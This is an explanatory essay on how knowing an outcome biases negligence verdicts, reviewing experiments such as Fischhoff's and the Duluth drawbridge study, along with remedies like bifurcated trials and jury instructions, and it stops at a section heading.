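# Hindsight bias in negligence judgments and the liability of AI developers

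## What negligence law asks of jurors, and how a known outcome interferes

Negligence law requires a person or firm that harms someone by failing to take reasonable care to pay for the damage. Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overstate how likely or foreseeable it was beforehand. Jurors in a negligence trial have to decide whether the defendant took enough care given what a reasonable person could have known before the accident, but they already know that the accident happened. If that knowledge makes ordinary conduct look careless, careful defendants will sometimes pay for harm that the law did not require them to prevent. A reasonable-care standard for a new industry, such as AI development, would then be stricter in practice than as written.

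### The legal test

To win a negligence suit in the United States, according to *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995), a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care (duty) and did not meet it (breach), and that this failure caused (causation) an injury or loss (damage). Jurors need to know the outcome to decide causation and damage, but they must judge breach ex ante, meaning by what the defendant knew or should have known before the event, even though they sit ex post, after it. Maggie Wittlin's *Hindsight Evidence* quotes a 1943 opinion in which Judge Learned Hand described thinking of the duty of care "as though it were imposed before the event".

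Hand also wrote the best-known definition of breach, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A defendant who skipped a precaution is liable if B is less than P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an injury without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a warehouse owner could install an alarm for $30,000 a year, and that without it there is a 1% chance each year of a fire that does $2 million of damage. The expected loss is 0.01 × $2,000,000, or $20,000, which is less than the alarm costs. Going without the alarm is therefore not negligent, even in a year when a fire happens. A juror who thinks the chance was 2% gets an expected loss of $40,000 and reaches the opposite verdict. The correct verdict depends on whether the chance was above or below 1.5%, and in a real trial nobody can look up the chance. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters,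 1999) explains that a mistaken finding of negligence is unjust to the defendant and encourages others to spend more on avoiding accidents than the foreseeable risk warrants.

Knowing about the fire can make a juror more likely to find negligence in three ways. It may raise the juror's estimate of P, which is hindsight bias. It may make the juror less tolerant of a risk whose size is not in doubt, which is outcome bias. Or the juror may correctly infer something from the fire about what the owner did or knew, which is not a bias.

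### Hindsight bias

The standard demonstration comes from Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of real events: a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two cases from psychotherapy. Each description came with four possible outcomes. Some students read only the description, while others also read a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened. Different groups were told different outcomes, so most of these reports were false. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been.

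In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability than students who had read no ending, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Students who read no ending put the chance of a British victory over the Gurkhas at 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. The outcome students believed also affected how they weighed the evidence. In one version of the war study, they rated the relevance of the detail that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses at 5.78 out of 7 if they believed the British had won, and 4.11 if they believed the Gurkhas had. A juror reading a defendant's old inspection reports is in much the same position, since the warning that came true now stands out from the ones that did not.

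This result alone does not show a mistake, because Fischhoff concedes that some of the change could be legitimate learning. Someone who hears that the British won may have learned something about mountain warfare. Two further experiments address most of that concern. In one, students who knew the outcome had to answer as if they did not. In the other, they had to guess the answers of students elsewhere who did not know it. Knowing the outcome was no help in either task, because the students had to reproduce the view of someone who did not know it. The gaps were still 9.2 and 8.7 points. Guessing what an uninformed person thought also resembles a juror's job more closely than the original task does.

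On average, telling people that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it. If the same effect applied in the warehouse case, jurors would see a 1% risk as a 2% risk, and the verdict would flip. This is an extrapolation, since the outcomes Fischhoff studied had baseline estimates between 6% and 44%, although the increase tended to be larger for the less likely ones.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. It also lists two failures, by Pinto in 2024 and by Seda and colleagues in *Hindsight Bias* (2025). But the evidence for the bias goes beyond that work. Wittlin cites two meta-analyses, of 122 and 95 studies, that reported "small" and "small to medium"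 average effects. Effects of that size can still matter in court. The older meta-analysis estimated that when people judge an unfamiliar matter and the event did occur, at most somewhere between 7% and 27% of them would decide differently because of the bias.

It is less clear how well people can set aside an outcome they already know. In an experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew the outcome lowered their average estimate from about 59% to 49% when the instructions switched from hindsight to foresight, a drop as large as the usual bias. Fischhoff's students, however, hardly adjusted. Perhaps part of the gap in some studies comes from how people understood the question, not from an inability to set the outcome aside. The bias also seems to require some uncertainty. Wittlin notes that Mark Kelman and colleagues (1998)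 found no bias where people could easily calculate the probability.

### Outcome bias

A bad outcome can make people judge a decision more harshly, even when everyone agrees on the risk. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described to 20 students a 55-year-old man whose heart condition had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The man lives in one version of the case and dies in the other. Every student rated the decision in both versions, which were placed far apart in a list of fifteen cases. The scale ran from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

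The physician's decision scored 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. On the scale used, the first score is close to "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too", and the second means that the two choices were about equally good. Both versions stated the 8% figure, so nobody had to estimate it, which left little room for hindsight bias in the strict sense.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Those seven still showed the bias, as did all four students who said they had not taken the outcome into account. The study had only twenty students, and some of them remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which would have shrunk the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the study with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and reported the result in *Outcomes Affect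 Evaluations of Decision Quality*.

The students may have been judging sensibly. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, suggests they may have imagined that the physician knew things about this patient that the description left out, in which case the death is a clue that the physician ignored a warning sign. This is a fair point about the surgery cases, but it applies much less to another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, in which a man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. The participants knew that a fair roulette wheel would settle the gamble and that the man had no information beyond theirs. On a scale from −30 to 30, his decision to gamble scored 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

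Sanchirico also wonders whether people who call a decision "bad" sometimes just mean that it turned out badly. Baron and Hershey tested for this by counting only the ratings from people who said that the outcome should not affect their ratings. These people still showed a bias, but it was a modest 2.9 points on the same scale.

A juror with outcome bias can estimate B, P and L in the Hand formula correctly and still find against the defendant, because the juror applies a stricter standard of care after learning the outcome. Experts may be prone to this too. Peters describes a study in which anesthesiologists judged the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong, and ratings of appropriate care fell by 31 percent when the injury was permanent rather than temporary. However, the study did not fix the risk in advance, so the drop could reflect outcome bias, hindsight bias, or a reasonable suspicion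 that worse injuries follow worse care.

### When the outcome is evidence

That suspicion can be rational. Imagine 1,000 firms that run the same kind of plant. 200 are careless and have a 5% chance of an accident each year, and 800 are careful and have a 1% chance. In an average year, the careless firms have 10 accidents and the careful firms have 8. So if all you know about a firm is that it had an accident, the chance that it was careless is 10 in 18, or about 56%, up from 20% before. A juror who stayed at 20% would be ignoring evidence. But the 56% figure is still uncomfortable, because it already meets the more-likely-than-not standard for a civil plaintiff, even though 8 of the 18 firms were careful.

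Wittlin builds a theory of evidence on the premise that bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do. A bad outcome is therefore some evidence of a bad decision, and American courts generally admit evidence that makes a relevant fact even slightly more probable. How much the outcome should count depends on how much more often carelessness produces it than care does. A sponge left in a patient's abdomen is strong evidence of carelessness because careful surgical teams almost never leave one, while a heart attack after surgery is weak evidence because it also happens to the patients of careful surgeons. Courts already accept the extreme version of this reasoning under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury find negligence from the type of accident alone.

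Although every negligence plaintiff has suffered some harm, Wittlin argues that harm is still evidence of negligence because it distinguishes the cases in court from conduct in general. Only some of the drivers who change lanes on a given day are negligent, but the share is much larger among those who hit another car while doing it. Wittlin would have jurors start with the general rate of carelessness and then adjust for the accident. Judge Richard Posner and the legal scholar Edward Cheng would have them start at even odds, as a matter of fairness. Mixing the two approaches would be a mistake. In the example of the firms, a juror who starts at even odds and then also adjusts for the accident arrives at an 83% probability of negligence.

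The accident is informative only while jurors are unsure whether the firm was careful. If they have concluded from maintenance logs and testimony that the chance of carelessness is just 1%, the accident raises it to a little under 5%. If they know exactly what the firm did and what it knew, the accident adds nothing, because they can already judge whether the firm was careful, and careful firms have accidents too. Sanchirico similarly treats the outcome as a substitute for direct evidence of what the defendant knew. It is useful when the defendant was in a position to know about the danger and is now unable or unwilling to reveal everything it knew, but not once jurors have that information from other sources.

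An outcome can help a juror work out what the defendant did and how large the risk was, but not whether a risk of that size was acceptable. Wittlin imagines a father who looks after his children's money and bets half of it on black at roulette. The chance of losing is 52.6%, and whether he wins or loses has no bearing on whether the bet was prudent.

The question of what danger a reasonable person would have seen in the facts falls between these. Wittlin expects courts in ordinary negligence cases to leave it to the jurors' own judgment, with the outcome playing no role. When experts testify about the standards of a profession, she treats it as more like a question of fact, to which the outcome may be relevant.

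A juror who turns against a defendant after hearing about the accident might be making a mistake, drawing the same inference a statistician would, or doing some of each. Hiding the outcome from jurors, as some have proposed, would remove the evidence along with the bias. Sanchirico adds that if jurors draw too little of the legitimate inference, hindsight bias may compensate, and removing it would make verdicts worse. Peters points out that researchers had not tested whether foresight or hindsight estimates are closer to the true probability. People may underestimate risks beforehand. Even if they do, judging a defendant by the hindsight estimate would impose a standard that would not have seemed appropriate to a reasonable person at the time.

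Experiments with mock jurors compare people who know about the harm with people who do not. In one, participants judged a city that had not guarded against a flood. People who know about the harm usually judge the defendant more harshly. A study can show how much of that extra harshness is error only to the extent that both groups have the same information about the defendant's situation and neither has reason to think that the defendant knew more than that.

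## The flood and psychotherapist experiments

Kamin and Rachlinski adapted their flood experiment from a real lawsuit, *Petition of Kinsman Transit Co.* (1964). In their version, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge over a river that usually freezes from December to April, when no boats need to pass. The city could pay an operator through the winter to watch the weather and raise the bridge if the river threatened to flood. Some participants decided whether the city should hire the operator. Others learned that a flood had happened and judged whether the city had been negligent in not hiring one.

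### The drawbridge

Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates listened to about 30 minutes of acted testimony with slides. Twenty-five heard a meeting of the city's planning committee, and the other 51 heard a trial. In the trial version, the city had decided against hiring an operator, and during the bridge's first winter a barge broke loose in a sudden thaw. The barge and some ice jammed under the bridge and dammed the river, flooding a bakery, and the bakery's owner sued.

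The same six witnesses appeared in the same order in both versions. A meteorologist said that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. An engineer warned that ice, debris or loose boats could get caught under the bridge. A dock inspector with ten years on the job had never seen a boat break loose in winter. A retired inspector remembered four or five breaking loose in 40 years but could not recall the specific occasions.

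The chairman or judge then reduced the decision to whether the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so under the Hand formula the operator was worth hiring above that threshold. The judge told the trial groups to estimate that chance from what was known when the city made its decision.

At the committee meeting, 6 of 25 people (24%) would have hired the operator and the other 19 would not. In the ordinary trial, 15 of 26 people (57.7%) found the city liable for not hiring the operator.

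The remaining 25 participants heard the same trial with a debiasing instruction. The judge reminded them that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to imagine how "the event in question may have happened differently or not at all". The city's lawyer also asked them to picture the waste of paying someone to sit in a booth all winter watching for floods. These measures made almost no difference. Fourteen of the 25 (56%) found the city liable.

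These figures are rough because the groups were small. The gap between the committee meeting and the two trial groups combined is 33 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11 to 54. Knowing about the flood very probably mattered, but the effect could have been modest or very large. The estimate for the instruction is even less informative. It is close to zero, with an interval extending about 27 points either side, so the instruction could have removed most of the bias or made it much worse. Kamin and Rachlinski conclude that instructions alone are apparently unable to reduce the bias, but 51 people are too few to establish that. They also point out that in the experiments where thinking about other outcomes had helped, participants had to state reasons why things might have gone differently. Participants here only had to think about other outcomes.

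### Was it wrong to find the city liable?

The testimony put the flood risk just below the threshold for negligence, at five dangerous years in 60, or 8.3%. A juror who improperly adds the new flood to the record gets 6 years in 61, or 9.8%, which is still below the threshold. So simple counting does not justify a verdict against the city, even with hindsight.

Laplace's rule of succession, a standard alternative to the raw frequency when the record is short, adds one to the number of bad years and two to the total. It gives 9.7% before the flood and 11.1% after it, so a single flood pushes the estimate of a juror who uses the rule over the 10% line. The new figure is a rational estimate of how dangerous the river is, but finding the city negligent because of it is still a mistake, since the city could not have counted a flood that had not happened yet.

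Neither calculation quite answers the judge's question, which was about a preventable flood and not just high water. If a flood also needs something to get stuck under the bridge, the chance was probably lower than 8.3%. But the retired inspector's count of four or five boats in 40 years comes to between 10% and 12.5% a year. A juror may legitimately use an accident to work out which witness was right about conditions that already existed, and the barge gave the trial groups some reason to believe the inspector. People at the committee meeting did not have that evidence. This difference probably explains only a little of the 33-point gap, but it means that not all of the gap can count as bias.

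The gap also depends on how close the case was. Participants who wanted the operator estimated the flood risk at 15.85% on average at the meeting and 17.78% at the trials. Those who did not want the operator estimated it at 7.03% and 6.53%. Weighted by the number of people on each side, the overall averages were about 9% for the meeting and 13% for the trials. This shift of roughly four points changed a third of the decisions because the two averages fell on either side of the threshold above which the operator was worth hiring. If that threshold had been 50%, the same shift would have changed very few decisions.

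Kamin and Rachlinski raise another problem with these estimates. Among participants who reached the same decision, knowing about the flood hardly affected the probability they gave, and 5% and 15% were especially common answers. Participants may have decided whether the risk was above or below 10% and then picked a number nearby. Or they may have decided whether to blame the city and then picked a number to match. In the second case, the extra verdicts against the city would reflect outcome bias, and an instruction about estimating probabilities would address the wrong bias.

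There are several other reasons for caution:

- The trial groups heard nothing about the burden of proof, because the committee meeting had no equivalent. In a real trial, a juror who cannot tell whether the risk was above 10% should find for the city, so the omission may have enlarged the effect.
- Nobody deliberated. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that most lawsuits settle, which means that individual lawyers and clients often make the judgment that counts.
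- A committee meeting asks how to spend money, while a trial invites people to assign blame. Kamin and Rachlinski doubt that this explains the result, but add that a city that took reasonable precautions and then lost in court would be no better off if it did.
- The people at the meeting may have been the ones who misjudged the risk, by underrating something that had not happened yet.

The use of student participants is less of a worry. Kamin and Rachlinski cite an experiment by Casper and colleagues (1989) on police searches, whose legality does not depend on what the police find. Both students and adults called for jury service were more sympathetic to the person suing the police when the search found nothing.

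### The violent patient

The second experiment concerns psychotherapists whose patients may hurt someone. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists can owe a duty to people who are not their patients. *Tarasoff, the doctrine of special relationships, and the psychotherapist's duty to warn* (Schopp and Quattrocchi, 1984) quotes the rule, which applies when a therapist determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient presents "a serious danger of violence to another". The therapist must then take steps to protect the potential victims. The words "should determine" leave a lot of room for hindsight, because once a patient has become violent, it seems that the therapist should have recognized the danger.

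LaBine and LaBine (1996), in *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*, gave 297 community residents written cases about the treatment of potentially dangerous patients. In one version the patient became violent, in another the patient did not, and the third gave no outcome. In the case that Peters describes, the therapist had taken some precautions, such as alerting the police, and the question was whether the therapist should have done more. Residents rated how foreseeable the violence was, how reasonably the therapist had acted, and whether the therapist was negligent.

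Residents who read that the patient became violent rated the violence as more foreseeable and the therapist's actions as less reasonable, and were more likely to find negligence, than residents in either of the other groups. The abstract gives the direction of these differences but not their size. LaBine and LaBine considered these differences consistent with the older meta-analysis of hindsight bias.

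The psychotherapist experiment is a better test than the flood experiment in one respect. Every participant judged a therapist after the fact, so the contrast between a meeting and a trial cannot explain the result. But the experiment is more exposed to Sanchirico's objection about legitimate inference. A therapist sees a patient's manner and hears things that a short description leaves out, so residents may have taken the violence as a sign that there had been something to notice. The city in the flood experiment, by contrast, had little private knowledge of the river.

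LaBine and LaBine suspect that the same thing happens in real courts. They point to *Davis v. Lhim* (1983), in which a patient shot and killed his mother when she tried to stop him from firing a shotgun in his aunt's home. According to Peters, the only evidence that he had ever threatened her was a note from an emergency room visit two years earlier, which said that he "keeps threatening his mother for money". The Michigan court decided that she was a foreseeable victim. That note seems unlikely to have stood out as the crucial warning before the shooting, but one case cannot show what the judges would have thought if they had not known the outcome.

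### Judges, jurors and a derailed train

Later experiments tested whether hindsight also affects punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish a defendant and which usually require more than negligence, such as a conscious disregard of a serious danger. Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, showed jury-eligible citizens a videotaped case about a railroad that federal safety officials had ordered to stop using a hazardous stretch of track. A third of them judged the case as it stood before any accident and decided whether the railroad should comply. The rest learned that trains had kept running and that one had derailed and polluted a river, and they decided whether the railroad was liable for punitive damages.

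People who knew about the accident differed sharply from people who did not on almost every measure. But the amount of damage, $240,000 or $24 million, made no difference. This is surprising because Bigus and Georgiou (2025), in *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, summarize other research as showing that the bias grows with the severity of the outcome.

In *What Juries Can't Do Well* (1998), Hastie and Viscusi compared 277 citizens with 95 state judges who answered a survey about the same case. Among the citizens, 33% decided against the railroad in foresight and 67% in hindsight. The figures for judges were 15% and 25%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hastie and Viscusi took this as evidence that judges are less susceptible to hindsight bias. Exxon, which then faced a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, paid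 for part of the research.

For *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* (1999), Lempert obtained the experimental materials from Hastie and found that the two versions of the case differed in more than the accident. People in the foresight group read that derailments usually do little damage, and that the one cargo likely to do serious harm, detergent, typically filled a single tank car in a train of about a hundred. People in the hindsight group read neither point. They learned that a tank car of detergent had burst and devastated a trout hatchery, and that the railroad had already been found negligent. With such different information, the groups should have disagreed even without hindsight bias.

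Lempert also noticed that the headline figures combined citizens who acted as jurors with an equal number who gave their personal opinion. The table shows Lempert's breakdown.

| Participants | Against the railroad, foresight | Against the railroad, hindsight | Estimated chance of a serious accident, foresight | Estimated chance of a serious accident, hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens acting as jurors | 37% | 59% | 37% | 56% |
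| Citizens giving a personal opinion | 29% | 75% | 32% | 63% |
| Judges | 15% | 25% | 20% | 36% |

The gap in verdicts was 22 points among people acting as jurors and 10 points among judges. With groups of this size, the difference between those two gaps has a margin of error of about 23 points, so it could easily be chance. The judges' smaller gap is statistically clear only if the comparison includes people who were not acting as jurors. The increases in estimated risk were nearly the same, at 19 points for jurors and 16 for judges. But the judges thought an accident less likely to begin with. Lempert suggests this may be because all of them had signed up for a program in law and economics, which may attract judges who are friendlier to business.

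In their reply, *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, Hastie and Viscusi (2002) argue that flaws in the materials cannot explain a difference between judges and jurors, because both groups saw the same ones. This is a reasonable defense of the comparison, but it does not support the estimate of how far hindsight moved either group, and they chose not to rebut the criticisms of the scripts in detail. The railroad experiment is therefore weak evidence about the size of the bias, and weaker evidence that judges are much better than jurors at resisting it.

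### Professionals who judge negligence

Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan's 2016 study was a cleaner test with judges. According to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, they gave 84 German judges a criminal negligence case, either with or without the outcome. Judges who knew the outcome thought the harm had been more foreseeable, which led them to find negligence more often. This pattern fits hindsight bias better than outcome bias, although a judge who had already decided to convict might also have raised the foreseeability rating to match.

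Knowing the outcome affected the judges' ratings of whether the specific harm that occurred was foreseeable, but had no significant effect on their ratings of whether some harm was foreseeable. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suspect that the general question was too vague, and that judges who knew the outcome understood it differently from judges who did not. If the result is real, hindsight may bias courts more when they ask whether the defendant should have foreseen this particular chain of events than when they ask whether the defendant should have foreseen some harm.

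Results for psychiatrists were more mixed. In *Hindsight Bias Among Psychiatrists*, LeBourgeois, Pinals and colleagues (2007) asked 235 psychiatrists to review two invented cases. In one, an emergency room psychiatrist sent home a man with suicidal thoughts. In the other, a hospital released a young man who had arrived with thoughts of killing someone. Half of the reviewers were told that the first patient shot himself two days later and that the second killed a man after five days. All were reminded to rely only on the hospital chart, which makes it harder to explain the results as the reviewers' guesses about what the treating psychiatrist might have seen.

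Reviewers who knew the outcomes gave higher ratings of the risk at the time of release, but they were not significantly more likely to say that the care fell below the professional standard. This may be because psychiatrists judge care by what their colleagues normally do, which a higher estimate of the risk does not change, or because the study was too small to detect the effect. Among reviewers who did not belong to the main American organization for forensic psychiatry, those who knew the outcome tended to find negligence more often in both cases, but there were only about 60 people in each group. Members of that organization showed no significant bias even in their risk ratings. That result may not hold for forensic psychiatrists in general, since only about a quarter of the psychiatrists who should have received an invitation took part.

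More recent work has not overturned the basic finding. Bigus and Georgiou cite an experiment by Strohmaier and colleagues (2021), along with the flood and railroad studies, as evidence that people who know about a bad outcome see it as more foreseeable and the defendant as more negligent. They also mention the judge and scholar Richard Posner's suggestion that jurors may apply a stricter standard of care than the researchers have in mind. But they note that this doesn't explain why jurors would want such a strict standard. Posner's suggestion also fits the flood experiment poorly, because the judge there had fixed the standard at 10%.

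Real trials differ from all of these experiments in ways that could weaken the bias. Peters mentions higher stakes, richer evidence, personal accountability and group deliberation. Lempert adds that a competent defense lawyer would spend much of the trial reconstructing how things looked before the accident. Hastie and Viscusi doubt that deliberation would help, because research on groups suggests that discussion rarely corrects a strong bias that most members share. A jury in which 57% of members initially favor the plaintiff, as in the flood experiment, could still find for either side. The experiments are good reason to expect that knowing about an accident pushes jurors toward finding negligence, but they don't show how many real verdicts it changes.

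## Bifurcated trials, jury instructions and standards fixed in advance

If knowing about an accident makes jurors harsher, a court can try to keep that knowledge from them, help them set it aside, or ask them a question whose answer does not depend on it. Legal scholars have proposed remedies of each kind since the late 1980s, and American courts already use some of them.

### Splitting the trial

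In an ordinary bifurcated trial, jurors decide liability before they hear the evidence on damages. Peters credits David Wexler and Robert Schopp with proposing this in 1989 as a remedy for hindsight bias in malpractice cases. Jurors in the first stage still know that someone was hurt, but they may not know how badly, so the split can remove only the part of the bias that depends on severity. The evidence on how severity affects the bias is mixed, so the size of that part is unclear.

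Defendants win more often when courts split trials. Peters cites a 1963 analysis by Zeisel and Callahan, in which defense verdicts rose from 34% to 56%. In a simulated trial by Horowitz and Bordens (1990), plaintiffs won 87.5% of the time when jurors heard everything together and 62.5% when liability came first. However, plaintiffs who won split trials received larger awards. At those win rates, awards would have to be 40% larger for defendants to pay as much overall. Perhaps jurors who doubt liability in a single trial compromise by finding for the plaintiff but awarding less, which is harder to do in two stages.

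These results do not show that splitting the trial reduced hindsight bias. Plaintiffs may have won less often because jurors who had not heard about their suffering felt less sympathy. A lower win rate is an improvement only if the extra defense verdicts go to defendants who took reasonable care, and the win rate does not measure that.

An outcome-blind trial goes further, because jurors judge the defendant's care before learning what happened. Schopp and Wexler (1989), in *Shooting yourself in the foot with due care*, credit this idea to a conference paper that Poythress gave the same year on lawsuits over the release of dangerous patients.

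Another of Schopp and Wexler's examples shows how such a trial might run. Brown, a hypothetical outpatient, tells his therapist that he has bought brass knuckles and will use them if a man at his local bar pushes him again. When she mentions warning the man, Brown yells that he will never come back if she tells anyone he is in therapy. She believes she can best protect everyone by keeping him in therapy and persuading him to leave the weapon at home. Suppose she does this, Brown attacks the man anyway, and the man sues her.

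In the first stage, jurors would hear about Brown's history, his threat and the therapist's reasons, and experts would explain how a competent therapist handles such a session. The jurors would decide whether she should have done more to protect the man, without hearing what Brown did next. If they found she had acted reasonably, the trial would end. If not, they would learn about the attack in the second stage and decide whether the right precaution would have prevented it, and how much she owed.

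Jurors can guess the outcome even when a bifurcated trial withholds it during the first stage. People rarely sue a therapist over a threat that was never carried out, and jurors can see the plaintiff in court. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) points out that the plaintiff may have to testify in the first stage, perhaps in a wheelchair or a neck brace. Jurors might even blame the defendant for an injury unrelated to the case. Some witnesses would also have to testify twice, which adds to the cost.

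Experts can also bring knowledge of the outcome into a bifurcated trial, because they may have read the whole file. LeBourgeois and colleagues found that psychiatrists rated the risk higher when they knew the outcome. A court could ask experts to form their opinions from a file that stops before the attack, which might be worth doing even in an ordinary trial.

Secrecy would also keep jurors from drawing the legitimate inference Sanchirico describes, which here is that Brown may have looked more dangerous in the session than the therapist's notes suggest.

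Christine Jolls, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler (1998) proposed a version that needs less secrecy. According to Peters, it applies when either of two choices could have led to a lawsuit. Jurors would hear about the dilemma but not which choice the defendant made. For example, a food processing plant might have to decide whether to treat its waste with a chemical that lowers the risk of bacterial infection but raises the risk of cancer. Brown's therapist arguably faced a similar dilemma, since a patient might also sue over a breach of confidentiality. But most negligence cases don't involve such a dilemma, as with Duluth, which nobody would have sued for hiring a bridge operator.

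### Telling jurors to ignore the outcome

Warnings about hindsight bias are easy to give but often fail. Fischhoff told participants that people exaggerate what they would have known and asked them to do everything they could to avoid doing so, but this had no significant effect. The judge's instruction in the flood experiment did no better. The psychologist Hal Arkes remarked that motivated participants "merely perform the suboptimal behavior with more enthusiasm". Peters explains that people who learn an outcome rebuild the story so that the earlier facts lead up to it. They do this largely without noticing, so they do not know what they would have to undo.

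Exercises that require people to produce reasons have worked better. Lowe and Reckers (1994) asked members of an Arizona jury pool to rate auditors. The average rating was 4.91 among participants who did not know the outcome and 2.97 among those who knew the auditors' client had later gone bankrupt. A third group also knew this, but first estimated the chances of several better outcomes and supplied one of their own. Their average was 4.21, so the exercise removed about two-thirds of the gap. In a study by Arkes and colleagues (1988), neuropsychologists who listed one piece of evidence for each of three possible diagnoses no longer showed a significant bias.

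Having jurors write down evidence for another outcome plausibly works better than the flood instruction because they must go back and find the facts that the story left out. If they are only asked to imagine other outcomes, they can agree that things might have gone differently and leave the story as it is. But these studies also used different cases and participants, so the writing may not be the only reason for the better results.

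Exercises that ask people to explain alternative outcomes can also overcorrect. Peters describes an experiment by Nario and Branscombe (1995) in which explaining one alternative eliminated the bias, while explaining several pushed estimates below those of people who had never learned the outcome. According to Conklin, a similar exercise made no difference among state judges.

Rachlinski (2000), in *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts*, is more pessimistic about eliminating hindsight bias. He argues that the few researchers who claimed to have done so either confused participants about what had happened or asked a question that did not require them to judge as if the event had not yet happened. He also thinks that the partly successful exercises, such as diagramming how events could have gone differently, are too foreign to a courtroom. Peters suggests a compromise, apparently untested, in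 which jurors could take notes and the defense lawyer could ask them to list the evidence for each side's story.

A lawyer's argument may reduce hindsight bias more than a neutral warning does. In a mock trial by Stallard and Worthington (1998), knowing the outcome raised findings of negligence from 29% to 57%. The figure fell to 37% when the defense lawyer told jurors that the plaintiff wanted them to be a "Monday-morning quarterback" and urged them not to second-guess the defendants. Conklin reports that Clarkson and colleagues (2002) found no effect from an instruction that only described hindsight bias. A longer version that explained what the auditor could not have known, and called it "inappropriate and unfair" to use that information, did work. Jurors may respond better to an appeal to fairness than to a description of the bias. They may also just be following an explicit request.

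Conklin suspects that most instructions fail because they come too late, after jurors have absorbed the outcome. To test an earlier instruction, he recruited 132 Americans online in 2021 and gave each one of two short cases. In one, a student wearing a mask and carrying a fake gun jumps out at his roommate as a prank, and the roommate's grandfather has a heart attack. In the other, a speaker at a political rally uses inflammatory language, and attendees kill two congressmen the next day. Half of the participants first read a warning that people overestimate how likely an event was once they know it happened, and a request to view the facts as if they did not know the outcome.

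Participants then estimated how likely the defendant's behavior had been to lead to injury. The average estimate was 56.0% without the warning and 41.9% with it (p = 0.007). The effect was clearer for the prank (p = 0.018) than for the rally (p = 0.073).

This is promising, but Conklin's conclusion that the warning is "highly effective" goes too far. He measured probability estimates, not verdicts, and a lower estimate need not change a verdict. Refraining from the prank would have been almost no burden, so under the Hand formula the student was negligent whether the chance of injury was 56% or 42%. Every participant also knew the outcome, so there is no foresight estimate to show whether the warning removed part of the bias, removed all of it, or overcorrected. And since the warning told participants that their estimates would be too high, some may have lowered their answers to comply.

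Conklin also did not compare an early warning with a late one. Other studies give little reason to think that timing determines whether a warning works. The instruction in the flood experiment failed even though the judge gave part of it before the evidence, and the successful appeal in Stallard and Worthington's study came in a lawyer's closing argument.

### What courts allow

Georgia has more experience with hindsight instructions than any other state. The trial judge in *Holbrook v. Fokes*, an appeal decided by Birdsong (1990), had told the jury that a doctor who made an assessment with reasonable care was not negligent merely because hindsight proved it wrong. A later standard version of the instruction added that negligence means failing to guard against what is "probable and likely to happen", not what is "only remotely and slightly possible".

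The Georgia Supreme Court rejected the addition in *Smith et al. v. Finch et al.* (2009). Several doctors had diagnosed a boy with a viral illness when he had Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a rare and sometimes fatal tick-borne disease. His parents' experts testified that doctors should treat for it on slight suspicion because it is so dangerous and no quick test exists. The jury found for the doctors, but the court reversed the judgment. Presiding Justice Hunstein concluded that the instruction had in effect told jurors to disregard the parents' experts.

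The Hand formula makes the same problem clear. Suppose that one child in 200 with these symptoms has the disease, that missing it does $5 million of harm, and that prompt treatment prevents this harm. The expected loss from not treating is $25,000 per child, far more than a course of antibiotics costs. An instruction meant to stop jurors from inflating the probability of harm told them to ignore small probabilities, however large the loss was.

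The court kept the sentence about judging the original assessment by reasonable standards but dropped the statement that "the concept of negligence does not include hindsight", which a majority thought repetitive and likely to overemphasize the point. Two justices would have kept it because it was accurate. Hunstein noted that courts in South Carolina and Alabama had approved simpler instructions to judge care by the facts at the time.

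Schopp and Wexler also raised the possibility of having experts explain the bias to jurors. In 2025 the Idaho Supreme Court ordered a new trial because a judge had allowed such testimony. An emergency room had treated a man for vertigo when, his family claimed, he was having a stroke. A doctor testified for the defense about hindsight bias in general, without discussing the patient's care. The court held that jurors already know that "hindsight is 20/20", and that the testimony amounted to an expert endorsement of the defense's argument.

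Rost, in *I'm Not an Eye Doctor, But I'm Here to Help You*, replies that people can know the saying without understanding the bias. The experiments support this, since the flood instruction used that phrase and did not help, but they do not show that an expert would do better. Rost notes that other courts have also refused such testimony, while lawyers can still make the point in closing arguments. Stallard and Worthington found that making it there had an effect.

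### Changing the standard

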